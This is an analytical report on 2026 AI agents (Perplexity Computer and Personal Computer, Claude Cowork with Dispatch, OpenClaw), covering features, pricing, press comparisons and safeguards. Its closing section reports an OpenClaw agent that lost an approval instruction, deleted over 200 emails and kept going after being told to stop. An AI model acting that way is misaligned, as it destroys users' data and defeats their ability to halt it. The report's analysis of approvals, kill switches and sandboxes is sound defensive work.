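Zieminski tried Computer on the night it launched and writes in *Perplexity Computer* that by morning it had produced two small apps, four research packets and an automation. Over the next two weeks, Zieminski used it to build websites, research pipelines and a tool for newsletter subscribers, and found it consistently faster and more accurate than expected. This work used up the monthly 10,000 credits and a one-time bonus of 35,000, together worth $450. Two automations needed so many credits that Zieminski had to buy more.

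The worst failures were also expensive. Zieminski describes a Reddit user who asked Computer to find and fix bugs in a program of 280,000 lines. The run took about 40 minutes and used 21,000 credits, and trying to upload the result to GitHub used another 2,000. The total cost was $230, more than a month's Max subscription. Another tester spent $200 when a software installation failed and the agent kept trying to repair it instead of stopping.

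An agent that gets stuck can keep trying, and every attempt costs money. Zieminski advised watching the agent on any unfamiliar job and leaving it alone only with tasks it had already mastered. This is sensible, though it makes an agent that works around the clock somewhat less appealing.

Under the refund policy in force by September, Perplexity restored credits if a task failed because of an error on its side, such as a crashed tool. It did not restore them if the agent finished the job badly or the user stopped it halfway, even if the user stopped it because the agent was repeating itself without making progress.

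In a November review, Zieminski gave Computer 9 out of 10 for turning research into a finished document, 7 each for small apps and recurring work, and 5 for predictable costs, even though Perplexity had begun showing users the plan before a task started and a running count of credits. Zieminski scored it 7.5 overall and recommended it for research-heavy work that someone checks before it goes out. These are the scores of one enthusiast writing for others, but the pattern fits the other accounts. Computer was strong at research and documents, weaker when software had to be installed and deployed, and hard to budget for throughout.

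Perplexity's own figures are more flattering. The company said that Computer had saved it $1.6 million in labour and done 3.25 years of work in four weeks, based on 16,000 queries. With a 40-hour week, 3.25 years is about 6,800 hours, so the claimed saving works out to roughly $240 an hour, a management consultant's rate. Much of the work Perplexity's staff requested would surely have cost less, and Cult of Mac was right to call the numbers marketing.

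### Why pay a company without its own frontier model?

Other companies made all the leading models in Perplexity's agent. In March, Axios asked why a customer would pay Perplexity $200 a month instead of going directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Perplexity argued that no single model is best at everything and that the differences are growing. "They are not commoditizing. They're specializing," an executive told VentureBeat, calling Claude Opus 4.6 excellent at coding but "a terrible writer". By that reasoning, a marketing team would do better with Gemini and an engineering team with Claude, so a company with both teams would need both models. Perplexity also counted a new frontier model every 17.5 days in 2025, so a customer tied to one provider would spend much of the year without the best model for some job.

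Its main evidence was a change in how business customers used the service. In January 2025, two models handled more than 90 per cent of enterprise tasks, but by December no single model handled more than 25 per cent.

The shift is large, but it is weaker evidence that customers need many models than it first appears. Perplexity's software chooses the model for many of these tasks, and executives acknowledged that better routing on their side was part of the cause. To that extent, the figures reflect Perplexity's own choices, and using them as proof of customers' needs is circular. They also measure how often models are used, not how well they perform. Better evidence is Srinivas's statement to Goldman that more than half of enterprise users choose several models themselves in a single working day. The most useful test would compare Computer with a single-model agent such as Claude Cowork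 on the same tasks. In March, VentureBeat still listed this comparison as an open question.

OpenClaw users can also combine models from different companies, so Perplexity's selling point against OpenClaw was convenience. Its choice of models did set it apart from Cowork, which uses only Anthropic's. Perplexity also had its own search index, which it said no longer relied on Google or Bing.

Perplexity's weak point was its reliance on models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which also competed with it. Any of them could raise prices or restrict access. Srinivas said he was not worried. He told Goldman that Anthropic and Google had sent congratulations on the launch, and that Perplexity would adapt if access changed. The change of orchestrator in May suggests it could cope with losing one supplier. Perplexity also ran some Chinese open models in its own American data centres, so no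 outside supplier could withdraw them. But losing several suppliers at once would have left it with a much weaker product.

When Computer launched, Semafor raised the opposite danger, that the leading models could become equally good at everything, leaving little reason to switch between them. Perplexity therefore needed the models to stay different enough for the choice to matter, but similar enough that it could replace any one of them. This was roughly true in spring 2026, but Perplexity could not control whether it would last.

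The company's history is another reason for doubt. Asplund (2026) writes in *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* that Perplexity was early with cited AI search, shopping and an AI browser, and that larger companies typically caught up within six to twelve months. Asplund thinks agents could be different if Perplexity learns enough from its users' workflows to choose models and plan jobs better than a newcomer could. That is plausible, but Anthropic and OpenAI collect similar experience from their own agents and can use it to improve their models as well as the harness.

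## Claude Cowork, Dispatch and computer use

Anthropic supplied the model that first directed Perplexity's agent and also sold a competing agent, Claude Cowork. Cowork launched on 12 January 2026, three months before Personal Computer. By the end of March, users could send Cowork tasks from a phone and let it operate the apps on their screen.

### Claude Code for people who don't code

Cowork grew out of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic noticed that programmers were also using Claude Code for "almost everything else" and put the same harness into the Claude desktop app, where users didn't have to type commands in a terminal. Cowork was meant for office work such as sorting a downloads folder, making a spreadsheet of expenses from screenshots, or drafting a report from scattered notes.

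The user picked a folder and described the result they wanted. Claude then made a plan and worked through it, reading, editing and creating files in that folder. It could not open files elsewhere unless the user granted access. Users could queue more jobs without waiting for the first to finish. Cowork supported connectors from the start, and Claude could use websites if the user paired Cowork with Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.

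The model ran in Anthropic's data centres, but the commands and scripts it wrote ran on the user's Mac. They ran inside a virtual machine that used Apple's Virtualization Framework, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Announces Claude CoWork* (2026). A buggy renaming script could therefore damage files in the folder the user had chosen, but it should not have been able to affect the rest of the computer. Many OpenClaw owners bought a Mac mini to get this kind of separation.

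Cowork began as a research preview for subscribers to the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). Pro subscribers got it four days later, and business customers a week after that. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list scheduled tasks under 25 February, the day Perplexity launched its cloud agent. At that stage, scheduled tasks ran only while the user's computer was awake.

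### One conversation on two devices

Anthropic released Dispatch to Max subscribers on 17 March and to Pro subscribers within two days. Users set it up by updating the Mac app and scanning a QR code with their phone, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with Claude Dispatch for Cowork*. A Dispatch entry then appeared in the phone's Claude app. OpenClaw's users sent instructions through WhatsApp or Telegram, whereas Dispatch worked only through Anthropic's app.

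The phone and the computer showed the same conversation, which never reset. For each task, Claude opened a separate session on the computer, using Claude Code for programming and Cowork for everything else. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* explains that Claude sent back the result, such as a memo or spreadsheet, without showing every step. The user got a notification when the work was done or when Claude needed approval.

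A single conversation is convenient because the user can write "send me the file from this morning" and Claude can identify the file. But users could not start a new one, even though Anthropic advises people who reach their usage limits to begin a new conversation for unrelated work. The separate sessions should have reduced this problem by keeping most of the detailed work out of the main thread.

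Computer use followed on 23 March, also as a research preview. Until then, Claude could reach files, connected services and web pages, but had no general way to operate desktop apps. Computer use let it click and type in them when neither a connector nor the browser would work. Claude had to ask permission before using each new app, Anthropic blocked some apps by default, and users could stop Claude at any time. Anthropic said complex tasks sometimes needed a second try.

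Both features depended on the user's own computer, which had to be awake with the Claude app open. The phone only sent it instructions.

### A briefing from the lunch queue

In *I used Claude's new Dispatch feature for a month*, Gioino (2026) suggests a good test case. You are stuck in a lunch queue with a meeting at 2 p.m., so you ask Claude to find the latest proposal, summarise the last email thread, list the open questions and draft three points to raise.

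In April 2026, the job would have gone roughly like this. Your message appears in the Dispatch conversation, and the Claude app on your office laptop picks it up. Claude recognises this as office work and opens a Cowork session. It checks your calendar through a connector to see who you are meeting, then finds the thread through the email connector. The proposal is a file on the laptop, so Claude looks for it in a folder you have connected. If it finds three versions, it has to work out which is the latest, which may not be the one named "final_v2".

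If the proposal refers to sales figures in a desktop program that has no connector, Claude sends a request to your phone to use that program. If you agree, it takes screenshots and clicks through the menus until it finds the numbers. This is probably the slowest part of the job and the most likely to go wrong.

The briefing arrives in the conversation. You can ask for a shorter version while you're in the queue, or open the same conversation on the laptop when you get back. If the laptop goes to sleep after Claude has read the email but before it has found the proposal, the work stops and you have no briefing for the meeting.

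### What reviewers managed

MacStories tried 13 tasks on the day Dispatch launched and put the chance of success at "about a 50/50 shot". Finding and summarising information on the Mac worked well, but sharing it did not. For example, Claude could locate a screenshot but couldn't send it to someone else. A request for unfinished tasks in the to-do app Todoist failed with an authorisation error. When the reviewer asked for screenshots of Apple's Shortcuts app, Claude returned images with "shortcuts" in the filename. Dispatch was also so slow that the reviewer sent several requests before realising that Claude was working on all of them.

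This is the closest thing to a measured success rate, but with only 13 tasks, a true rate of 30 or 70 per cent could have left the same impression. The test also took place six days before computer use launched, so Claude had fewer ways to operate apps than it did by the end of the month.

Gioino's month with Dispatch is more useful for judging everyday work, although it didn't include a count of successes and failures. Claude found a particular download among hundreds when given the right keywords, picked out the important emails, and turned receipts into summaries for expense reports. It still had trouble opening Shortcuts or sending a screenshot outside the Claude app, even though computer use was available. Sometimes Gioino could have found the file by hand in seconds. Several of these tests closely match ones MacStories ran, including adding a web address to a database in the note-taking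 app Notion, so the two reviews are not entirely independent evidence.

Dispatch also required Gioino to leave a laptop at the office that was always running and unlocked, which was "unnecessarily unnerving". Fortune's IT department insisted on a spare test laptop. Gioino decided to let Claude search, summarise and draft freely, but to require approval before it sent, deleted or bought anything.

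That division seems right for an agent at this level. A bad summary wastes a few minutes if the user checks it, and Tom's Guide's *I tried Claude's new Cowork feature* tells readers to always review the results. But checking is harder on a phone than at a desk, particularly if the result is a spreadsheet.

### Plans and prices

Cowork comes with Anthropic's paid plans. These were the prices in early December 2026, from Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*:

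| Plan | Monthly price | What Anthropic recommends it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pro | $20, or $17 if billed annually | Quick tasks, such as organising a folder |
| Max | $100 | Everyday use on longer, more complex tasks |
| Ultra | $200 | Handing off work throughout the day |
| Team | $20 per seat | Groups of 2 to 150 people |

Perplexity's paid plans also started at $20, but each task used credits. Anthropic's subscription includes a limited amount of use, which Cowork uses up faster than chat does. A Claude Pro subscriber could run a small job every morning at no extra cost if their total use stayed within the plan's limits.

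Anthropic does not state on its price page how many tasks those limits allow, so customers can't easily tell in advance which plan they need. A Cowork user who chooses too small a plan is more likely to have to wait than to get a surprise bill, because Anthropic charges for use beyond the limits only if the user has agreed to it.

### From the laptop to the cloud

Anthropic made Cowork generally available on 9 April. On 7 July it began moving the work to its own servers, so subscribers could start a task in a web browser or on a phone, close the laptop and collect the result later. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* gives the example of a client briefing scheduled for 6 a.m. on Monday. Even if no device is on, Claude reads the email threads, call transcripts and recent news, writes the briefing and leaves a follow-up email as a draft.

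Before Claude Cowork came to web and mobile, users had to keep the desktop app open and lost track of a task's progress when they walked away, as SiliconANGLE pointed out in *Anthropic brings Cowork out of the desktop and onto web and mobile* (2026). The new version reached Max subscribers first. Users could still keep the work on their own computers, according to TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*.

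Consumers had that choice for three months. Since 6 October, new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run in the cloud, and Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says that users cannot switch back. When a cloud task needs a file from the user's computer, Claude fetches a copy. To run tasks on their own machines, these users have to use Claude Code in the desktop app. Perplexity moved the opposite way in the same month with its fully local mode for the Mac.

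Dispatch lost most of its purpose once Cowork ran in the cloud. Anthropic still offered it to all Pro and Max subscribers in August, but by the end of October it was closed to new users. Cloud sessions are more reliable, but they do not replace everything Dispatch did:

| | Dispatch | Cowork in the cloud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the work runs | The user's computer | Anthropic's servers |
| If the computer is asleep | The task stops | The task continues without local files |
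| Can a task started on the phone use the computer's folders? | Yes | No |
| Conversations | One, which never resets | As many as the user wants |

The third row matters most for the lunch-queue example, because a cloud session can reach folders on the user's computer only if the user started the session on the desktop or scheduled it, and only while the desktop app is open. In December, a new subscriber who thought of the briefing in the queue could get the emails and the calendar entry, but not a proposal stored only on the laptop. To include the proposal, they would have had to start the session before leaving the desk. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* describes smaller losses. For example, Claude does not keep working files that it hasn't delivered to the user.

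On 16 September Anthropic also began merging Cowork with ordinary chat. In the new version the user types a request, and Claude decides whether it needs Cowork's tools. Claude Code stayed separate. In *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant*, Nolan (2026) describes the merger as part of an industry push towards a single app for everything, with OpenAI planning something similar.

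Nolan also points out the risk of higher costs. A study by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that agentic coding tasks used about 1,000 times as many tokens as simple chat reasoning tasks. If Claude treats a quick question as a project, the subscriber will reach their usage limits sooner. Anthropic advises users to tell Claude when a short answer is enough, so they still have to make some of the choices that the merger was supposed to remove.

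By December, Cowork was an established product, but computer use was still a research preview. Claude also asked for permission less often by default. Anthropic was rolling out an automatic mode on consumer plans that lets actions go ahead unless a software check flags them as risky. Permanently deleting files still requires the user's approval. In late October, Anthropic had opened a preview of another app, Claude Duet, in which Claude "works as a proactive agent".

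### Anthropic as Perplexity's supplier

Perplexity launched Computer with Claude Opus 4.6 as its orchestrator 20 days after Anthropic released the model. Anthropic's own customers could use the same model, so someone who wanted a folder of contracts summarised could pay Perplexity for an agent directed by Claude or pay Anthropic for Cowork.

Anthropic could earn money either way, so this was not obviously bad for the company. Srinivas told Fortune that model makers benefit when other companies build those models into larger workflows. This was his main reason for not worrying that a supplier would limit Perplexity's access. Five weeks later, Anthropic changed its terms for another outside agent.

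### The end of flat-rate OpenClaw

Until April, many people ran OpenClaw on an ordinary Claude subscription. Late on Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny of Anthropic announced on X that this would stop, and the change took effect the next day. OpenClaw could still use every Claude model, though some headlines called the change a block. Users now had to pay by the token, either with an API key or through a new "extra usage" charge on their account, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) reported that Anthropic softened the change with a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

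Cherny said Anthropic had not built its subscriptions for the way these tools used them. A rough calculation supports this. OpenClaw's default for Claude accounts is an hourly heartbeat, and an idle agent that sent its full history each time would use about 72 million tokens a month. Even at an illustrative $1 per million tokens, that would be $72 of computing a month for a subscriber who pays $20.

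Cost was only part of the explanation. Cherny also said that Anthropic was "prioritizing our customers using our products and API". Cowork was one of those products, and its users kept their flat rate. Cowork and OpenClaw could use the same model for the same task, but only Cowork users could cover that use with their subscription. This gave OpenClaw users a reason to switch to Cowork, whether or not Anthropic intended it.

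The Next Web (2026) reported that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher. At that rate, a $20 subscriber would pay $1,000 a month, so the figure can only describe very heavy use. Steinberger, who had tried to talk Anthropic out of the decision, called it a betrayal of open-source developers, but he was not a neutral critic because he worked for OpenAI.

The rule was still in force in July, when Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) quoted the warning shown to subscribers who connected an outside harness. In October Anthropic relaxed its position slightly by giving Max and Team subscribers, but not Pro subscribers, monthly API credits for running their own apps and agents. Subscribers could presumably use these credits with OpenClaw, since it works with an API key.

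### Was Srinivas right not to worry?

Events in spring 2026 support Srinivas on the narrow question of access. The April change applied to individuals' subscriptions, while a company that builds Claude into its own product normally pays for the API. Cherny had named API customers among those Anthropic was prioritizing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, and Perplexity was using it as its default orchestrator before 4 May. Perplexity therefore got the model after the OpenClaw change and after Personal Computer had become a direct competitor to Cowork.

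His other argument, that Perplexity could adapt, also looks sound, as the May switch to GPT-5.5 suggested. On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5, a more powerful model it had launched three days earlier, and restored it on 1 July. A product that relied on that model alone would have struggled for those 19 days, but Perplexity could send the work to other models.

Still, the OpenClaw episode showed that Anthropic could change its terms over a weekend with about a day's public notice. The congratulations Srinivas received from a competitor in February would not protect Perplexity from a similar change, though a large customer might have a contract that guarantees more notice.

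Price was the more serious danger. Anthropic could sell heavy use of Claude at a flat rate in its own agent while charging outside companies by the token. If Perplexity paid anything close to the public API price, it had to cover that cost, add its own margin and still persuade customers that a mixture of models was worth more than Claude alone. Orchestration let Perplexity reduce the bill by sending easy steps to cheaper models. But customers could already see the gap in May, when both companies offered a Mac agent for $20 a month and only Anthropic's price included a regular allowance of work.

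## How the press compared the three products in March and April 2026

In March most reporters introduced Personal Computer as Perplexity's version of OpenClaw. When it reached customers in April, some compared it with Claude Cowork instead, but several outlets kept comparing it with OpenClaw. One outlet that had compared it with Cowork in April returned to the OpenClaw comparison by May.

### March: "a more secure OpenClaw"

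Reporters were comparing Perplexity's agent with OpenClaw before Personal Computer existed. On 26 February, the day after Perplexity launched its cloud agent, Computer, Goldman wrote in Fortune, "To my ear, Computer sounds like an OpenClaw for everyone else."

Perplexity announced Personal Computer on 11 March. Axios called it "similar to OpenClaw", and the blog post *OpenClaw vs Perplexity Personal Computer* (2026) repeated the phrase that week. Hall at 9to5Mac described Perplexity's February agent as the company's "own version" of the OpenClaw idea and Personal Computer as a further step. Neowin's *Perplexity launches Personal Computer* (2026) began with OpenClaw, said every major company was now trying to build something like it, and put Perplexity "next in line".

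In The Verge's *Perplexity’s Personal Computer turns your spare Mac into an AI agent*, Hart (2026) wrote that Perplexity was pitching the software as more secure than agents like OpenClaw. TechRadar called Personal Computer "Perplexity's answer to OpenClaw". In *Perplexity builds "Personal Computer" based on Mac mini*, heise online described it as arriving "in the OpenClaw style" and asked in a picture caption whether Perplexity hoped to benefit from the hype.

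In *Beyond Search*, an eWeek article of 13 March, Curry (2026) also found the two similar. But Curry noted, as heise online had, that people talk to OpenClaw through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, while Personal Computer puts its own input bar on the Mac's desktop.

The Information grouped Perplexity's "version of OpenClaw" with NVIDIA's NemoClaw and Genspark Claw. Genspark, a startup, rented each user a virtual computer in Microsoft's cloud for $80 or $140 a month. Genspark Claw was closer in design to Perplexity's February agent than to Personal Computer, because it kept the agent off the user's own machine.

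Perplexity announced a business version of Computer at the same conference. *Perplexity takes its ‘Computer’ AI agent into the enterprise* (2026) presented the company as a competitor to Microsoft and Salesforce instead.

The press also compared OpenClaw with Anthropic's Dispatch, released on 17 March. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026), published on 23 March, lists Dispatch and Personal Computer among the products that followed the excitement around OpenClaw. It quotes Gael Breton, co-founder of the marketing site Authority Hacker, who called Dispatch "OpenClaw for grown-ups" and estimated that it could do 90 per cent of what OpenClaw does.

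### April and May: Cowork, Codex and Siri

Perplexity released Personal Computer for the Mac on 16 April. Google had released a Gemini app for the Mac the day before that could analyse whatever was on the user's screen, as Bloomberg's *Google Debuts Standalone Gemini App for Apple’s MacOS* (2026) reported. On the same day as Perplexity's release, OpenAI gave Codex similar abilities to work with files and apps on a user's Mac.

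Engadget introduced Personal Computer as a product like "Claude Cowork (and, as of today, OpenAI Codex too)". It also compared one of Perplexity's examples, tidying a messy folder, with what Anthropic had done in Cowork. Thurrott compared starting a task from a phone to using Cowork with Dispatch.

Other outlets covering the same release described the product differently. Hall still called it "inspired by OpenClaw". AppleInsider (2026) contrasted it with Apple Intelligence, the AI features built into Apple's devices, which have tighter boundaries and do more of their processing on the device. MacRumors named no competitor.

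On 7 May, when Perplexity opened Personal Computer to Pro subscribers, Engadget wrote that the company had been trying to compete with "the likes of Claude Cowork" and to get ahead of Apple's delayed AI version of Siri. The same article mentioned OpenClaw in explaining why someone might run the agent on a Mac mini. Thurrott now compared Personal Computer with OpenClaw but not Cowork, and heise online again compared it with OpenClaw. Powered by AI's *Perplexity’s Personal Computer is now available to everyone on Mac* (2026) called it an "answer to OpenClaw and other local AI agents".

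### Which comparisons came from Perplexity

The claim that Personal Computer was more secure than OpenClaw came from Perplexity, and Axios, The Verge and Neowin all attributed it to the company in March. Srinivas had already criticised OpenClaw by name in February. The claim was useful to Perplexity because it drew on OpenClaw's fame while suggesting that people should avoid OpenClaw.

Perplexity named no competitor in the announcement that Hall quotes. Reporters chose the phrases "answer to", "own version" and "inspired by", which imply motives that Perplexity had not stated. OpenClaw may well have influenced Perplexity, but the February agent grew out of a Slack bot for Perplexity's own staff, so "inspired by" is at best a partial explanation.

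The Cowork comparisons also came from reporters. None of the Perplexity statements quoted in the April coverage mentions Cowork or Dispatch. Perplexity had a good reason not to present Anthropic as a rival, since it was using Anthropic's model to direct its agent. One news digest made the products sound more like rivals when it summarized Engadget's April article, changing "like Claude Cowork" to "competes with Claude Cowork".

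### Why Cowork became a natural comparison

Personal Computer and Cowork both changed between Personal Computer's announcement on 11 March and its release on 16 April. Cowork gained Dispatch and computer use within two weeks of the announcement, so reporters looking for a similar product had a much closer match at the release than they had a month earlier.

Meanwhile, Perplexity's product had come to look less like OpenClaw. In March, the company talked about a dedicated Mac mini running day and night, which was how OpenClaw's fans used theirs. By April it was an app for any recent Mac, and Perplexity demonstrated it on to-do lists and messy folders, the kind of work Cowork did. The launches from Google and OpenAI that week probably also encouraged the press to group it with big companies' desktop apps.

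Perplexity announced Personal Computer on 11 March, six days before Dispatch appeared, so the announcement was not a response to Dispatch. Perplexity also promised that day that users could control Personal Computer "from any device, anywhere", so it did not get the idea of phone control from Dispatch either. There is no reason to think that Dispatch was a reply to Perplexity, since six days is very little time to build and release such a feature. Perplexity could have been responding to Cowork itself, which had been out since January. Soon after the announcement, the software company Nadcab listed Claude alongside OpenClaw among Personal Computer's rivals.

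### The products side by side in late April

The table shows the products as they were in the last week of April 2026, before Perplexity's $20 plan included Personal Computer and before Cowork moved to the cloud.

| | OpenClaw | Claude Cowork with Dispatch | Personal Computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the model runs | Usually a model company's data centre; the owner's machine if it is powerful enough | Anthropic's data centres | Data centres, with Perplexity's software choosing the model |
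| Where actions happen | The owner's machine | The user's computer | The user's Mac and a sandbox on Perplexity's servers |
| Who sets it up | The owner, starting in a terminal | The user, who installs an app and scans a QR code | The user, who installs an app, grants permissions and picks folders |
| Choice of models | Almost any, including local ones | Claude only | More than 20, from several companies |
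| Remote control | WhatsApp, Telegram and other chat apps | Claude's phone app | An iPhone |
| Operating systems | macOS, Windows and Linux | macOS and Windows | macOS 14 or later |
| Price | Free, plus the cost of the model | From $20 a month | $200 a month |

Some reporters compared Personal Computer with OpenClaw and others with Cowork, and both comparisons had a basis. Personal Computer resembled Cowork in how people installed it and in its reliance on a company's servers, and it resembled OpenClaw in its choice of models. All three could work on the user's own files and take instructions from a phone, and all needed a computer that stayed on.

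The largest difference was price. Personal Computer cost ten times as much as the cheapest plan with Cowork. OpenClaw was much less tied to Apple. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes running it on an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for developers, and AMD's *Agent Computers* links to instructions for PCs with AMD chips.

### What a first year would have cost

Suppose someone in the United States starts using an agent in late April 2026. They close their laptop at night, so they buy a Mac mini for $599 to keep the agent running. This assumes that prices stay the same for 12 months, and the sums leave out tax, internet service and electricity.

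The cost of OpenClaw depends on the model. The Hugging Face author could "get very far" with a $10-a-month subscription to MiniMax, a cheaper model, but warned that an expensive one could easily cost $50 in a day. The table includes the $10 subscription and an illustrative moderate cost of $100 a month.

| Choice | 12 months of use | With a Mac mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw, $10 a month for the model | $120 | $719 |
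| OpenClaw, $100 a month for the model | $1,200 | $1,799 |
| Cowork on the $20 Pro plan | $240 | $839 |
| Cowork on the $100 Max plan | $1,200 | $1,799 |
| Personal Computer, billed annually | $2,004 | $2,603 |
| Personal Computer, billed monthly | $2,400 | $2,999 |

None of the three required a Mac mini. Someone with a desktop Mac that could stay on would pay only the amount in the middle column. An OpenClaw owner who didn't need iMessage or other Mac features could buy an $80 Raspberry Pi instead, which brings the cheapest first year to $200.

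The options in the table don't get the same amount of work done, since a $10 model is likely to fail at jobs that Claude can finish. The table also leaves out the owner's time. The cheapest OpenClaw option saves $120 a year over Cowork, but eight hours of setup and repairs, valued at $15 an hour, would cancel that saving.

Neowin suggested that Perplexity's $200-a-month plan could be a legitimate alternative to paying for models with your own API keys, because those bills can rise fast. On the same Mac mini, OpenClaw costs as much as Perplexity when its owner spends $200 a month on models, or about $6.60 a day. At $50 a day, the owner would spend the price of a year's Perplexity subscription in 48 days, but such a heavy user would probably use up Perplexity's allowance too. The plan's 10,000 monthly credits would have cost $100 separately, so it was a poor bargain for anyone who only wanted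 more agent work.

Three weeks after the release, Perplexity changed the comparison by adding Personal Computer to its $20-a-month plan. A single job that uses 100 credits every morning would then cost $240 a year for the subscription and $365 for credits. That total of $605, before any bonus, is about $1,400 less than the $2,004 a customer could have paid up front in April for the same job.

### Errors that spread

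Customers supplied their own Mac for Personal Computer, which The Next Web described on 12 March as "software, not hardware". But some readers thought Perplexity sold a computer. C# Corner's *Perplexity AI Launches “Personal Computer”* described a nonexistent "pre-configured bundle" and specified a Mac mini with an M4 chip and 16 gigabytes of memory. The mistake is understandable given the product's name and Perplexity's talk of a dedicated Mac mini.

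A more common error was to say that the AI ran on the Mac. Hart wrote that the software could turn a spare Mac into "a locally run AI system". MENA Startup Digest's headline was *Perplexity’s On-Device Personal Computer AI Is Now Available For All Mac Users*, and C# Corner claimed that the Mac's own chip analysed sensitive data. HotHardware's *Perplexity’s Personal Computer AI Agent Is Now Available to All Mac Users* reported that the app took the system "off Perplexity's servers", but explained a paragraph later that work was split between those servers and the Mac.

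The app and many of its actions ran locally, but the models and most of the planning did not. Neowin reported this correctly on the first day. The next day, Slashdot's *Perplexity's 'Personal Computer' Lets AI Agents Access Your Local Files* (2026) cited Srinivas in reporting that heavy processing happened on Perplexity's servers. Perplexity still deserves some of the blame for the confusion. In May it said the app let its agent run "continuously, autonomously, and locally", according to Thurrott, although its next sentence mentioned a sandbox on Perplexity's servers.

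*Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* (Voorhees, 2026) still described the processing as "primarily cloud-based" as late as September. The agent could not run entirely on the Mac until 20 October, according to *Perplexity’s Computer can now run entirely on your Mac, even offline* (Hall, 2026).

This error matters because people assume "local" means private. *OpenClaw vs Perplexity Personal Computer* warned in March that many would buy Perplexity's agent expecting private, local AI. Writers made the same mistake about the competitors. OpenClawAI, a fan site, told readers that with OpenClaw "your data never leaves your machine", which is false for anyone using a cloud model. Engadget's May article correctly said that Perplexity's heavy processing happens in the cloud, but contrasted this with "similar tools" that it said ran entirely locally, although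 neither Cowork nor most OpenClaw setups did.

Reports also disagreed about which actions needed the user's approval. OODA Loop's *Perplexity pitches a more secure OpenClaw*, a summary of Axios' coverage, said the user had to confirm "all actions", and Chatly's *Perplexity Launches Personal Computer on Mac* repeated the claim in April. The Next Web, The Verge, Neowin and eWeek all reported that only sensitive actions needed approval. Their version is more credible, because an agent that needed approval to rename each of 300 downloads could not do the job overnight while its user slept. None of the four defined "sensitive", so readers could not tell how often the agent would need approval.

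### Where "rival" fits and where it misleads

Cowork was Personal Computer's closest rival. Perplexity and Anthropic both wanted to sell subscriptions to people who had office work to hand over, and few individuals would pay for two such agents. The competition became much more direct on 7 May, when both products had a starting price of $20.

OpenClaw competed with Perplexity for users but sold no subscriptions. Its popularity probably helped Perplexity by showing that people wanted such an agent. Asplund describes Perplexity Computer as building on the existing demand for OpenClaw while sparing customers the maintenance. By Asplund's figures, Perplexity's annualised revenue jumped 50 per cent in March and reached $500 million in April. Personal Computer can't explain the March jump because it wasn't yet on sale. Perplexity Computer, the cloud agent that reporters had been calling an OpenClaw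 for everyone else, might explain it.

The other comparisons were narrower. Dispatch was one feature of Cowork and matched Personal Computer only in offering control from a phone. Apple had not yet released the new Siri, so Perplexity could reach the market first, but nobody could yet compare how well the two products worked.

Of the three products, only Cowork and OpenClaw were available to Windows users in April. Perplexity released a Windows version of Personal Computer in August. The Verge's *Perplexity’s Personal Computer turns Windows PCs into AI agents* again described it as a "locally run AI system".

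## Whether Perplexity's agent was safer than OpenClaw

In February, Srinivas argued that Perplexity's cloud agent was safer than OpenClaw because it stayed off the user's computer. Personal Computer lacked that protection, so two weeks later, in March, Perplexity pointed to its controls instead. Neowin reported the company's claim that Personal Computer was more secure than agents like OpenClaw because users had to confirm every sensitive action.

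Macworld's *Perplexity's Personal Computer is a Mac mini running an AI OS* (2026) quotes Perplexity's announcement, which listed "a full audit trail" for every session and a kill switch. At the April release, Perplexity added a sandbox for new files and said users could reverse the agent's actions. According to Engadget, the company told customers that the agent should feel like a team, "not a rogue employee with keys to your most important data".

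### The deleted inbox

OpenClaw's best-known accident happened on 23 February 2026. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, had connected the agent to her main inbox and told it to wait for her approval before acting. The inbox filled the model's context window, so OpenClaw replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary, which left out the instruction to wait.

The agent began deleting emails. Yue told it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to go to the Mac mini to shut it down. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports that Yue lost more than 200 emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

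There was no attacker, and Yue had already taken the precaution of removing every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Her mistake was to rely on an instruction in the conversation. OpenClaw also has approval settings that work outside the prompt, but if a specialist in AI safety didn't use them here, many ordinary users wouldn't either.

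### What each safeguard can and can't do

Perplexity's safeguards deal with different kinds of failure:

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of sensitive actions | A serious step the user never wanted | Steps that don't count as sensitive; users who approve without reading |
| Audit trail | Uncertainty about what the agent did | The damage itself |
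| Reversible actions | Permanent loss from a bad edit, move or rename | Sent messages and copied data |
| Kill switch | A runaway task continuing after the user notices | Everything that happened before then |
| File sandbox | A faulty script or unfinished file damaging the Mac | Changes to existing files in connected folders |
| Cloud isolation | Malware in the agent's cloud workspace reaching the Mac | Harm through connected accounts or the link to the Mac |

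Requiring approval would probably have helped Yue most. If the harness blocks every deletion until the user agrees, the rule still applies even when it is no longer in the model's context. But this works only if Perplexity counts deleting an email as a sensitive action, and the launch coverage did not specify which actions counted.

The kill switch could have saved her the run to the Mac mini. Neowin describes it as remote, and a proper switch stops the software directly, whereas a "stop" message in a chat is more text for the model to interpret. But a user who is asleep can't use either one, and that is when an always-on agent is supposed to be most useful.

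Cloud isolation would have made no difference, because Yue had given the agent access to her email account. The cloud agent also connected to customers' accounts, so Srinivas's February argument was weaker than it sounded.

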